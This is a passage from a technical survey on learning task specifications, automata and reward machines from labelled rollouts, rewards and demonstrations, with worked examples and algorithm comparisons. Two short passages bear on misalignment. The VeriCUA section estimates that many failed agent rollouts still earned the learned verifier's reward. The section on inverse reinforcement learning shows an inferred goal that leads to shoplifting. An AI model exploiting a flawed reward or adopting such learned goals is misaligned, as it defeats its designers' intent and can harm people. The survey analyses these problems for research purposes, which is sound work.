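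OS-Themis and the verifier of Rosset and colleagues are general-purpose models given careful instructions, with no training on labelled rollouts. *VeriCUA* (not the program-writing system of the same name described earlier) trains its verifier on rollouts labelled by the benchmark's own checks. The verifier reads the list of the agent's actions and the most recent screenshots. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it sends a second model to inspect the computer in the state the agent left it. Training rewards correct verdicts, with a bonus for reaching them without an inspection, and penalizes wrong verdicts more heavily if the verifier skipped the inspection.

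On 414 desktop rollouts, the verifier's agreement with the benchmark's checks rose from 73.7 percent before training to 82.0 percent after. Without inspections, the trained verifier reached only 74.1 percent. An inspection can reveal an unsaved file or a wrong setting, but not a drink that left no trace in the kitchen, so the verifier would have to rely on the list of actions to detect the drink.

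*VeriCUA* then trained an agent on the verifier's rewards. Given four attempts at each of 280 tasks, the agent solved 123 tasks at least once before training and 132 after. With rewards from the untrained verifier, it solved 128 after training. During the agent's training, the trained verifier agreed with the benchmark on 81.4 percent of rollouts and had a false-negative rate of 4.6 percent, so successes it wrongly rejected can explain at most 4.6 points of the 18.6 percent disagreement. Unless the verifier often failed to reach a verdict, at least one rollout in eight was a failure that earned the reward.

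## Learning an automaton or reward machine from labelled traces

The networks in the previous section had to use the same labels to learn both what a drink looks like and how drinks affect the verdict. Designers who already have a reliable detector for drinking only need to learn g, the function from traces to true or false. People label whole rollouts, the labelling function turns each rollout into a trace, and an algorithm searches for a small automaton that gives each trace the same label people gave its rollout. Somebody can then draw the automaton and check it.

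### Five labelled traces

In this example, d is a step on which the agent drinks and n is any other step. The cup starts full and holds several drinks, so every order of d and n is possible. Labellers accept the rollouts d, nd and dn, and they reject n and nn.

No one-state automaton fits, because it would give every trace the same verdict. There are 64 two-state automata over two symbols (16 ways to arrange the four transitions, times 4 ways to choose the accepting states). Call the starting state A and the other state B. Since d and n have different labels, they must lead from A to different states, which leaves two cases:

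- Suppose d stays in A and n leads to B. Then A must accept, because of d, and B must reject, because of n. But dn now ends in B, and the labellers accepted it, so this case is impossible.
- Suppose n stays in A and d leads to B. Then A rejects and B accepts. The trace dn must end in B, so n must also stay in B.

The second case settles every transition except the one for a drink in B. The automaton can either stay in B, in which case it computes "has drunk", or return to A, in which case it computes "has drunk an odd number of times". Both fit all five labels because no trace in the sample contains two drinks.

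| Predicate | States | d, nd, dn | n, nn | dd | ddd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has drunk | 2 | true | false | true | true |
| has drunk an odd number of times | 2 | true | false | false | true |
| has drunk exactly once | 3 | true | false | false | false |

A label for dd decides between the two-state automata. If the labellers accept dd, only "has drunk" is left. If they reject it, the smallest automaton that fits is the one for an odd number of drinks, although they probably mean "exactly once". Preferring small automata is an assumption about which predicates people mean, and here it leads to a predicate hardly anybody would want. A label for ddd would correct the mistake.

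### Merging states

With longer traces and more symbols, nobody can work through the cases by hand. State merging starts with a machine that memorizes the sample and then simplifies it. The initial machine is a tree with one state for every beginning of a labelled trace. For the five traces it has six states: the start, d, n, dn, nd and nn. The algorithm tries to merge pairs of states, and undoes any merge that puts an accepting state together with a rejecting one:

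1. Merge d with the start. A drink now leads from the start back to itself, so dn and n become the same state. Their labels differ, so the algorithm undoes the merge.
2. Merge n with the start. This also merges nn with the start and nd with d. All the labels agree, so the merge stands.
3. Merge dn with the start. One accepts and the other rejects, so the algorithm undoes the merge.
4. Merge dn with d. Both accept, so the merge stands.

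Two states remain, with no transition for a second drink. For reward machines, *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* sends every missing transition to an extra state whose output is fixed but arbitrary. Here, the finished automaton would compute "has drunk" if the extra state accepts and "has drunk exactly once" if it rejects. The predicate's value after a second drink would therefore depend on a default set by the programmer.

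State merging is fast, running in time polynomial in the sample size, but it never undoes a merge it has accepted. Gaon and Brafman warn that a wrong merge, especially an early one, can dramatically change the final automaton. Many versions therefore start with the merges supported by the most labels.

### Searching for the smallest automaton

The alternative is to look for an automaton with one state that fits the labels, then one with two states, then three, until one is found. This is the smallest automaton consistent with the sample. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given set of labelled traces is NP-complete. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The same result holds for reward machines.

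Researchers often hand the problem to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For the five traces and k = 2, the formula could use 22 variables:

- 8 for the transitions, such as "d leads from A to B";
- 12 for where each of the six beginnings ends up, such as "dn ends in A";
- 2 for whether A and B accept.

The formula requires each state to have exactly one transition per symbol. It also requires the positions to follow the transitions (if n ends in A and d leads from A to B, then nd ends in B) and the labels to be right. With k = 1 the formula has no solution, since d and n would end in the same state. With k = 2 its two solutions are the two automata above.

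Modern solvers handle small machines well, and many predicates that people care about need only a few states. But *FORM* (2025), which proposes reward machines based on first-order logic, notes that learning soon becomes infeasible as the number of states or propositions rises. With eight propositions, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of true propositions at each step.

### Choosing which traces to label

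Gold's result applies to a learner that has only a fixed sample. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) avoids the difficulty by letting the learner ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner gives the teacher a trace and asks for its label. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a trace on which it is wrong.

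L* keeps a list of traces that stand for the machine states found so far, and a list of continuations that tell these states apart. Both lists start with only the empty trace, ε. Suppose the teacher has "has drunk exactly once" in mind:

1. The teacher rejects ε and n but accepts d. So d can't be in the same state as ε, and L* adds it as a second state.
2. L* asks where each symbol leads from d. The teacher rejects dd, which looks like ε, and accepts dn, which looks like d.
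3. Every transition now has a destination, and the automaton computes "has drunk an odd number of times". L* submits it as an equivalence query, and the teacher returns ddd as a counterexample.
4. L* traces the error to the step where it treated dd as equivalent to ε. One more drink makes the predicate true after ε but not after dd. L* therefore adds dd as a third state and d as a continuation that separates it from ε.
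5. Five more membership queries settle the remaining transitions, and the next automaton is correct.

The process takes ten membership queries and two equivalence queries. The states that L* discovers are the Myhill–Nerode classes from earlier, and it finds them one at a time by looking for a future that separates two pasts. Rens and colleagues cite a bound for reward machines on the order of |I|² + |I|mn² queries, where |I| is the number of symbols, n is the number of machine states and m is the length of the longest counterexample. This bound is polynomial, unlike the worst case for a fixed sample.

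A person could answer the membership queries by labelling rollouts. Equivalence queries are harder, because a person would have to confirm that an automaton is right about every possible trace, and people did poorly at a similar task in the capture-the-flag study. A practical substitute is to test the automaton on fresh labelled rollouts. An automaton that is wrong on more than 5 percent of rollouts has less than a 5 percent chance of getting all of 60 random rollouts right.

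When the labels come from rewards, the agent can answer the queries by acting. In Gaon and Brafman's method, the agent answers a membership query by trying to produce the trace and seeing whether a reward follows. For an equivalence query, it searches its stored traces for a counterexample and, if there is none, explores until it finds one. They prove that the method converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the automaton can express the reward, the underlying learning algorithm converges, and the agent keeps trying every action.

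Their implementation labels a trace negative if it can't answer the membership query within a fixed number of attempts, which can distort the learned automaton. Suppose the cup holds only one drink, so the trace dd (two drinks with no refill between them) is impossible. The correct automaton for "has drunk" has two states. If the implementation labels every impossible trace negative, the smallest automaton that fits the labels has four, because it must also detect two drinks in a row.

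Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, and compute the actions most likely to produce the trace that L* queries. The agent uses each hypothesized machine to earn rewards, and returns to L* when an observed reward contradicts the machine. If the agent earns less than a value set by a domain expert, it acts at random until it finds a counterexample, so it can keep an incorrect machine as long as it earns at least that value. Rens and colleagues prove that the expected reward eventually reaches at least the expert's value.

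### How many labels are enough

Most people who collect labels will have a random sample and no L*. A standard argument gives the number of labels they need. Let H be the set of candidate automata, and suppose one of them is wrong on more than a fraction ε of rollouts. The chance that it nevertheless matches the labels of m independent rollouts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such automaton in H matches them all is therefore less than |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to be at most δ gives

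m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the required number of labelled traces is (ln|H| + ln 20)/0.05. With n states and k symbols, there are nⁿᵏ ways to arrange the transitions and 2ⁿ ways to choose the accepting states.

| States | Symbols | Candidate automata | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,832 | 234 |
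| 5 | 4 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ | 774 |
| 10 | 8 | about 10⁸³ | 3,883 |

Three propositions can produce eight symbols. The last row has far more candidates than the first but needs only 27 times as many labels, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of |H|. At a minute per rollout, 3,883 labels would take about 65 hours.

The bound assumes that the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution, and the 5 percent error refers to that same distribution. Suppose only 1 percent of rollouts contain two drinks and none contain more. A sample of 144 then has a 24 percent chance of including no rollout with two drinks, in which case the learner may return the automaton for an odd number of drinks. That automaton meets the guarantee because it is wrong on only 1 percent of rollouts, but it would be wrong on every rollout of an agent that always drinks twice.

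A correct automaton must also be among the candidates, and every label and trace must be right. If some labels may be wrong, a different bound applies, (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²), which requires 1,570 labels for the 64 small automata and about 39,000 for the class with ten states. This bound guarantees only that each candidate's measured rate of disagreement with the labels is within 5 percentage points of its true rate.

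Finally, the argument assumes unlimited computation for finding an automaton that fits the labels. Gaon and Brafman cite a 1989 result by Kearns and Valiant that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn automata in general from random examples. So a few thousand labels can contain enough information to identify a good automaton even when no fast method is guaranteed to find it.

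### Learning the machine while the agent acts

A reinforcement learning agent can collect its own traces, which the environment labels with rewards. Several systems alternate between learning a policy for the current machine and replacing the machine when new evidence contradicts it. Three of these systems date from 2019. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduced JIRP, *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues) introduced ISA, and *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues) introduced LRM, short for "learned reward machine".

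| System | Data | When it looks for a new machine | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | traces with the reward at every step | the machine's rewards differ from those received | the smallest machine that fits |
| ISA | traces of successes, failures and unfinished episodes | the automaton puts a trace in the wrong category | an automaton with the fewest states that fits |
| LRM | traces from random actions, and later surprising ones | the next propositions are ones the machine treats as impossible | the machine that best predicts the next propositions |

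All three receive the propositions and a correct labelling function.

To see how JIRP works in the kitchen, suppose the true reward is 1 at the door if the agent has drunk water, and the first hypothesis is a machine that never gives a reward. Eventually the agent happens to fill the cup, drink and leave, and receives 1. The smallest machine that fits this trace has a single state and gives 1 for every arrival at the door. The best policy under that machine is to leave at once, but when the agent does so it receives nothing. JIRP must now use a machine with two states. It might choose one that gives the reward if the agent took any step before leaving. It would reject that machine once the agent fills the cup, pours the water away, leaves and again receives nothing.

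If a learned reward machine predicts too much reward, the agent soon exposes the error by pursuing that reward and failing to get it. A missing reward is harder to correct because the agent can discover it only through exploration. In both cases, the true reward must stay available throughout training. If people provide the labels, they have to keep labelling rollouts as the agent's behaviour changes.

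JIRP provably converges to an optimal policy if it always finds a smallest machine and episodes are long enough. The proof requires episodes of 2^(|S|+1)(|U| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| the number of machine states. This is 95 steps for the four-state kitchen and a two-state machine. For the 108 cells of the office world it is more than 10³², whereas the experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps. This length is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter episodes may also work. The experiments also used state merging, which is faster but does not have the convergence guarantee.

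JIRP still learned well in practice. In one task, a simulated car had to stop for exactly one time step at intersections on ordinary roads and not at all on priority roads. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while two other methods were still earning almost no reward after two million. In the office world it needed 150,000 steps, and the others had reached only 60 percent of the best reward after 200,000. One of the other methods was Q-learning with a bit for each proposition that recorded whether it had ever been true. Once the car has stopped at one intersection, these bits can't record whether it has stopped at a later one. Part of JIRP's advantage in the driving task therefore comes simply from having a suitable kind of memory.

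ISA uses less detailed labels, which are closer to what people could supply. Each trace is labelled a success, a failure or unfinished, and the automaton must end in its accepting state, its rejecting state or neither, respectively. A logic-programming system called ILASP searches for the rules that define the transitions. A longer version of the work, *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds constraints that stop the search from considering the same automaton under different state names. Ten interchangeable states can be named in about 3.6 million ways, so the constraints avoid a great deal of repeated search. In grid worlds and continuous-state environments, agents that learned their automata eventually earned about the same average reward as agents given handcrafted ones.

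The smallest automaton consistent with the traces may leave out a condition that the environment enforces. If the kitchen door unlocks only after the agent has drunk, every trace in which the agent goes through the door contains a drink. The smallest automaton for "went through the door after drinking" then checks only whether the agent went through the door. It classifies every trace possible in this kitchen correctly, but if somebody leaves the door unlocked, it will also accept traces in which the agent goes through without drinking.

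### Memory that the reward does not require

LRM instead learns a machine to serve as the agent's memory. In its main example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent can see only the room it is in. The reward is 1 for eating the cookie. A one-state machine reproduces this reward perfectly, since "the agent eats a cookie now" is a proposition. But a single state can't record which room the agent has already checked, which the agent needs to remember.

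Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that helps predict what the agent will see next. For each machine state and set of propositions, they count the different sets that followed in the data, and they minimize the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all steps. Without memory, entering the red room has two possible outcomes, a cookie or no cookie, so it adds log 2 to the sum. If the machine remembers that the blue room was empty, only one outcome is possible, and the step adds log 1 = 0. The search starts from a random machine, changes one transition at a time and avoids machines it has already tried.

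LRM learns its first machine from 200,000 steps of random behaviour. If the agent later sees something that the machine has no record of in that situation, LRM searches again and keeps the new machine only if it scores better on the search objective. In three environments with hidden information, LRM did far better than four standard methods, three of which used recurrent networks as memory. It came close to the best possible reward in two of the environments. The comparison favoured the other methods, because it shows their best run at each point but LRM's median run.

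Like the planning models in predicate invention, this objective would not find "has drunk" in the original kitchen, because remembering the drink doesn't improve any prediction. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a similar failure where a button changes how likely the agent's movements are to succeed but not which observations are possible, so remembering the button doesn't improve their method's predictions either. Matching the rewards can miss parts of the history that predicting the environment would identify, and vice versa. A method from 2025 infers two machines together, a reward machine for what the reward depends on and a transition machine for what the next observation depends on.

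### Learning without given propositions

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues listed two problems that nobody had solved: learning a reward machine and its labelling function together, and coping with a labelling function that makes mistakes. Hyde and Santos tackle the first by working directly with states, actions and rewards. Their algorithm assigns a machine state to the agent before and after every recorded step, under these rules:

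- Every episode begins in the same machine state.
- The machine state after one step is the machine state before the next.
- From a given machine state, identical steps (same state, action and next state) always lead to the same machine state.
- Identical steps between the same two machine states always earn the same reward.

The algorithm solves an integer linear program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers, to find an assignment with the fewest changes of machine state. It starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no assignment exists.

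The two kitchen histories from earlier end with identical steps, which earn 1 if the agent has drunk and 0 if not, so the machine must be in a different state in each history before those steps. Both histories start in the same machine state and begin with filling the cup, so the states must diverge at step 2. Either drinking changes the state and pouring doesn't, or pouring changes it and drinking doesn't. The second option corresponds to "has not poured water away" and fits both histories equally well. A third rollout, in which the agent walks straight out and earns nothing, rules out that option, so the algorithm arrives at "has drunk" without being told that drinking matters.

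Hyde and Santos report that their method recovers hidden reward machines in the office world and in a new environment, Breakfastworld. But it detects a problem only when exactly the same step occurs twice with different rewards. With camera images, hardly any step would repeat exactly, so the data would contain no conflicts for the algorithm to resolve. The program also needs K² variables for each recorded step, where K is the number of machine states. A hundred rollouts of 100 steps need 40,000 variables with two machine states and 250,000 with five.

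Neural reward machines are better suited to images. They replace the machine's deterministic transitions with probabilities, so gradient descent can train a network for the labelling function through the machine. The original version needs a known machine, but a fully learnable version from 2025 learns the machine and the labelling function together. Its symbols have no fixed meaning, so one might stand for raising the cup instead of swallowing if the two always occurred together in training. A designer would have to check what triggers each symbol before treating the machine as a definition.

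*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and Shehab and colleagues infer machines from an agent's behaviour, without using labels or rewards. The next section covers this problem.

### Learning from unreliable detectors

A single detection error can leave JIRP or ISA with no machine that fits the data. Suppose the detector misses the first kitchen agent's drink. Both histories now have the trace "nothing, nothing, door", but one earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. No deterministic machine can give both rewards for the same trace. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) proves this with a similar example about delivering coffee. Errors that don't make the data contradictory can still do harm, because the learner adds machine states to fit them.

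The most developed answer is Prob-IRM, from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026). It extends ISA to detectors that output a probability for each proposition, but still assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. This would suit a designer who has careful human labels for whole rollouts but unreliable event detectors.

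Prob-IRM turns each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by random draws. If the detector gives a drink a probability of 0.8 in a successful episode, about eight of the ten contain the drink. ILASP then searches for the machine with the lowest total penalty for complexity and misclassified examples. A machine that requires a drink misclassifies the two or so examples without one, but this adds less to the total than the extra rules needed to explain them. Rare outcomes get extra weight so that hundreds of failures don't outweigh a few successes.

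While acting, the agent uses independent belief updating, the method that misled the gold-digging robot, to keep a probability for each machine state. The policy takes these probabilities and the environment's state as input. The agent's reward is the machine's expected reward under this distribution.

Prob-IRM compares its belief about the machine's state at the end of each episode with the true outcome, and looks for a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6. It can't relearn whenever a trace contradicts the machine, because the trace is always uncertain. Suppose the machine accepts if the agent reaches the door after drinking and rejects if the agent reaches it without drinking. If the final belief is 0.8 for accepting and 0.2 for rejecting, the error is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the episode succeeded and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it failed.

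If the machine is right and the detector's probabilities are accurate, the average in this example is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, so the algorithm doesn't search for a new machine. With accurate probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average would be 0.61, and the algorithm would search again even though the machine was correct. The threshold therefore can't distinguish a wrong machine from an uncertain detector. A new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better on the examples, which limits the harm from unnecessary searches. In the experiments, performance changed little when the threshold varied.

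The paper compares Prob-IRM with three alternatives on tasks from the office and water worlds: ISA, an agent with a handcrafted machine, and an agent with a recurrent network and no machine. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first event in each task could be unreliable, and their positive detections were right 100, 90 or 80 percent of the time.

| Method | Office world (three tasks) | Water world (three tasks) |
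|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | close to the handcrafted machine, except on the hardest task at 80% | close to the handcrafted machine |
| ISA | good with perfect detectors, much worse with errors | the same on two tasks, failed on the third even with perfect detectors |
| Recurrent network | never solved a task reliably | slower on two tasks, no progress on the third |

ISA's failure with perfect detectors is weak evidence against its learning method. This version of ISA received new examples in large batches, and ILASP ran out of time. In the original experiments, ISA solved the same task.

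When every detector in the coffee task was unreliable, the learned machine did better than the handcrafted one. The handcrafted machine went directly to its success state when coffee and office appeared on the same step. False detections of both kept raising the belief that the task was complete, so some episodes ended too early. This belief rose more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that defines the task correctly therefore doesn't always work best with noisy detections.

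Long sequences remain difficult. With detections at 80 percent, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. At that level, a random draw keeps all five detections in a five-step sequence only about a third of the time, so correct examples become scarce. The search also gets slower. ILASP took less than 1 percent of the running time on the easier office tasks, but on the hardest one at the 80 percent level it averaged 27 percent and reached 75 percent in one run.

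Because Prob-IRM tolerates wrong examples, it also loses ISA's guarantee of reaching a correct machine after finitely many steps. That guarantee holds because each new machine ISA learns must fit every example seen so far. Prob-IRM may ignore an example when the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for adding a transition. The paper constructs a task in which visiting either A or B counts as success, and the algorithm switches forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. The switches soon become rare, with the hundredth needing about 500 million new traces, so the paper describes endless cycling as unlikely in practice.

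## Learning specifications from demonstrations and preferences

The automaton learners in the previous section relied on accepted and rejected rollouts, or on rewards that served the same purpose. Often a designer has only recordings of people doing the task, called demonstrations. In the kitchen example, these might be ten rollouts by people who knew the task, with no failed rollouts.

Demonstrations alone don't determine a predicate. The predicate that is true of every rollout fits any set of demonstrations, and a one-state automaton computes it, so a search for the smallest automaton that fits would return it. A predicate that accepts only the demonstrated rollouts fits equally well. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every finite automaton from positive examples alone, however many it receives. A method that learns from demonstrations therefore needs a further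 assumption, usually about how the demonstrators behave.

### Precedents in software

Programmers had the same problem with undocumented rules, such as the order in which a program must call a library's functions. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus named the task of inferring such rules "specification mining". They recorded the calls that working programs made, fitted a state machine to the recordings and removed its rarely used transitions. They assumed that working programs have few enough bugs that their common patterns reflect the correct rules. The resulting machine accepts only sequences built from common patterns, which rules out a specification that accepts every sequence. But a common pattern may be a habit that no rule requires.

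In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), Neider and Gavran use a satisfiability solver to find the smallest LTL formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. A single negative trace is enough to rule out a formula that is true of every trace. The method is similar to the automaton search in the previous section, but it finds a formula instead of an automaton. It also needs each trace to be labeled positive or negative.

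### Drinking more often than chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, make up for the lack of negative examples by comparing demonstrations with random behaviour. If demonstrators satisfy a specification much more often than an agent that picks its actions at random, they were probably trying to satisfy it. A specification that allows any behaviour gains no support from the demonstrations, because the random agent always satisfies it too.

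Let p be the share of demonstrators who satisfy a specification, and q the probability that random behaviour satisfies it. The method assumes that demonstrators satisfy the specification at rate p and are otherwise as random as possible, which is the principle of maximum entropy. Compared with its probability under random behaviour, each demonstration is then

- p/q times as likely if it satisfies the specification;
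- (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely if it violates it.

Suppose nine of ten demonstrators drink and leave, the tenth pours the water away and leaves, and an agent acting at random drinks in one episode out of ten. For "has drunk", the nine drinkers each contribute a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the tenth contributes 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The product is 9⁸, or about 43 million. For "anything goes", every factor is 1, so the product is 1.

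The table adds some rival specifications, with assumed values for random behaviour. The last column is the product of the ten factors.

| Specification | Demonstrators | Random behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything goes | 10 of 10 | 100% | 1 |
| has emptied the cup | 10 of 10 | 30% | 170,000 |
| has drunk | 9 of 10 | 10% | 43 million |
| has not drunk | 1 of 10 | 90% | 43 million |
| has drunk exactly once | 9 of 10 | 8% | 310 million |
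| matches one of the ten recordings | 10 of 10 | 1% | 10²⁰ |

The specification "has not drunk" gets the same weight as "has drunk" because the demonstrators' behaviour is equally far from chance under both. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude "has not drunk" by requiring that demonstrators satisfy a specification at least as often as random behaviour does.

The method ranks "has drunk" above "has emptied the cup" even though one person did not drink, so it can tolerate a faulty demonstration. The ranking depends on how often random behaviour satisfies each specification. If random behaviour emptied the cup in fewer than about 17 percent of episodes, "has emptied the cup" would rank higher.

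The last two rows show a bias towards narrow specifications. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if one specification implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower one scores at least as well. If all nine drinkers happened to drink once, "exactly once" scores higher than "has drunk". A specification that just lists the recordings would score even higher, so the designer has to leave such lists out of the set of candidates.

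The theorem also speeds up the search, because the algorithm can skip many of the broader specifications. In the experiment, a robot on a grid started with the rules that it must reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that, if it stepped in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. A small grammar of past-time formulas produced 930 candidates. The algorithm picked exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds, after computing the random rate for 172 candidates. The experiment covered only one task, and the correct rule was among the candidates, so it is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds.

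The 2017 formula also doesn't account for the fact that a demonstrator can't foresee chance events, such as slipping into the water. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, adapted a form of the maximum-entropy principle in which actions can depend on past events but not on future ones. They represent the possible episodes compactly, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length.

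### Conjecturing the missing labels

A list of 930 formulas is short enough to search, but there are infinitely many automata. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, turn the problem back into learning from labelled traces by guessing the labels. Their algorithm, DISS, repeats three steps:

1. Sample a small automaton that fits the labels guessed so far. At the start there are none.
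2. Work out how a competent demonstrator would probably act if this automaton defined the task, and find the points where the real demonstrations are surprising.
3. Take a rollout that departs from a demonstration at such a point, and reverse the label that the automaton gives it.

In the grid with water and lava, one demonstrator slips into the water and then detours to the drying tile. The detour would be unnecessary if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava. DISS therefore tentatively labels the direct route to the charger a failure and searches for a small automaton that rejects it. In the kitchen, DISS would label "walks straight out" a failure by the same reasoning, because someone who only wanted to reach the door would have no reason to stop and drink.

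DISS scores each automaton by its size plus the surprise of the demonstrations, which is the negative logarithm of their probability. The automaton that accepts every rollout is the smallest, but it gives the demonstrator no reason to prefer one rollout to another. A larger automaton scores better if it makes the demonstrations unsurprising enough to offset its size.

In one experiment, DISS received a single unfinished demonstration and the rules about charging and lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In another, it received two complete demonstrations and no rules. In both cases the best automaton required a visit to the drying tile between water and charger, and in the second it also treated lava as a permanent failure. Some other transitions were wrong, mostly those after the robot reaches the charger, because the grid and the time limit made the alternatives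 almost indistinguishable.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a fundamental limit of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in the available environment, only prior knowledge can distinguish them. For example, demonstrations in a kitchen with only a water tap can't show whether tea would also satisfy the task.

The experiments also simplified the traces by dropping blank tiles and merging repeated colours, which favours automata that don't count. If drinking were the only proposition in the kitchen, this would reduce three drinks to one, and DISS could never learn "has drunk at least three times".

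The basic algorithm also assumes that no two actions in a state have the same effect. This fails in the four-state kitchen, where drinking and pouring both lead to the counter with an empty cup. A modified version starts by treating such actions as equivalent and separates them once some candidate task gives them different values. The task "has drunk" would separate drinking from pouring, if the search reaches it.

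### Formula templates and a dinner table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), restrict the candidates to formulas built from three kinds of clause:

- something must always hold, such as "no collision" (G τ);
- the agent must eventually complete a subtask, if the conditions for it are met (π → F ω);
- the agent must not complete one subtask before another (π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁)).

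Here τ, π and ω are propositions, which the designer supplies along with the labelling function. "Has drunk" is a formula with a single clause, F drink. The learner has to determine which clauses the task includes.

The method uses Bayesian inference, combining a prior over formulas with the likelihood of the demonstrations to get a posterior. The prior includes each "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, so it favours formulas with many requirements. The ordering clauses have three alternative priors, which assume a single sequence of all subtasks, several independent sequences, or a set of branching trees.

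Under the main likelihood function, each additional clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula, because n clauses have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values and only one makes every clause true. Ten demonstrators who all drink therefore favour F drink over the empty formula, which allows any behaviour, by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations. If drinking is the only candidate clause, nine drinkers and one non-drinker favour F drink by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. The method that compares demonstrators with chance gave 43 million to 1 for the same data because it accounts for how rarely random behaviour leads to a drink.

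Ignoring the probability that a clause holds by chance saves the designer from having to model the environment, but it can favor clauses that are trivially true. "The agent never touches the ceiling" doubles the likelihood just as "the agent drinks" does, even if the agent can't reach the ceiling. The designer therefore has to choose the candidate clauses carefully.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to visit some places and avoid others, and on people setting a real dinner table. The table specification covered which objects must be placed, where they go, the order of placement and the absence of collisions. In both domains, the inferred specification was more than 90 percent similar to the true one. They measured similarity by dividing the number of clauses the two formulas share by the number that appear in either. A formula with the nine correct clauses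 and one extra one would score 90 percent.

An extended version of the study, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), describes such a superfluous clause. With the prior that assumes independent sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior that allows branching trees, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. The demonstrators had not been asked to follow this order, but did so in 67 of the 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues point out that an extra ordering rule does not make a robot set the table incorrectly, but only rules out some acceptable ways of setting it. If the usual order were sometimes impossible, however, the robot could fail at a task it could have completed without the rule.

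### Norms with temporal structure

Most work on learning goals from behaviour uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function instead of a formula. Stuart Russell and others have proposed it as a way to make AI systems act as people want. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that inverse reinforcement learning is inadequate for teaching ethical behaviour. One of their technical objections is that reward functions may be unable to represent norms with a complex temporal structure. People judge an action partly by what came before it, and when norms conflict, the order of someone's actions can show which norm they prioritise.

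"Leave only if you have drunk" is a simple norm of this kind. No Markovian reward in the kitchen expresses it, so inverse reinforcement learning that searches only Markovian rewards can't find it, even from perfect demonstrations.

Their most detailed example concerns bad demonstrators instead. An agent in a shop can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 dollars to the agent, and getting caught costs 100. Buying gains the agent 30 dollars. Stealing gains 60 − 100c on average, where c is the chance of getting caught, so it pays better if c is below 30 percent. A system that infers its goals from such agents will learn to shoplift. The state in this example already records whether the agent has paid, so temporal structure doesn't cause the problem.

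The natural reply to the temporal objection is to search among rewards that depend on history. The robot that learned not to recharge while wet had inferred a history-dependent rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that a Markovian reward learned from demonstrations can fail when the environment changes slightly. In their example, an agent had learned to reach the chargers and avoid lava. When one charger was removed, the agent took a path through the lava because that path now had the higher discounted reward. A formula that forbids entering lava would still apply after this change.

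Other researchers infer reward machines. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) extended Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a posterior over reward functions from observed behaviour, to rewards that a reward machine can express. According to Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, this method uses simulated annealing, a randomized search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. The designer must choose the number of machine states in advance and tune the search by trial and error. In Zhou and Li's (2022) method, the designer specifies everything in the machine except its reward values, which the method infers from behaviour.

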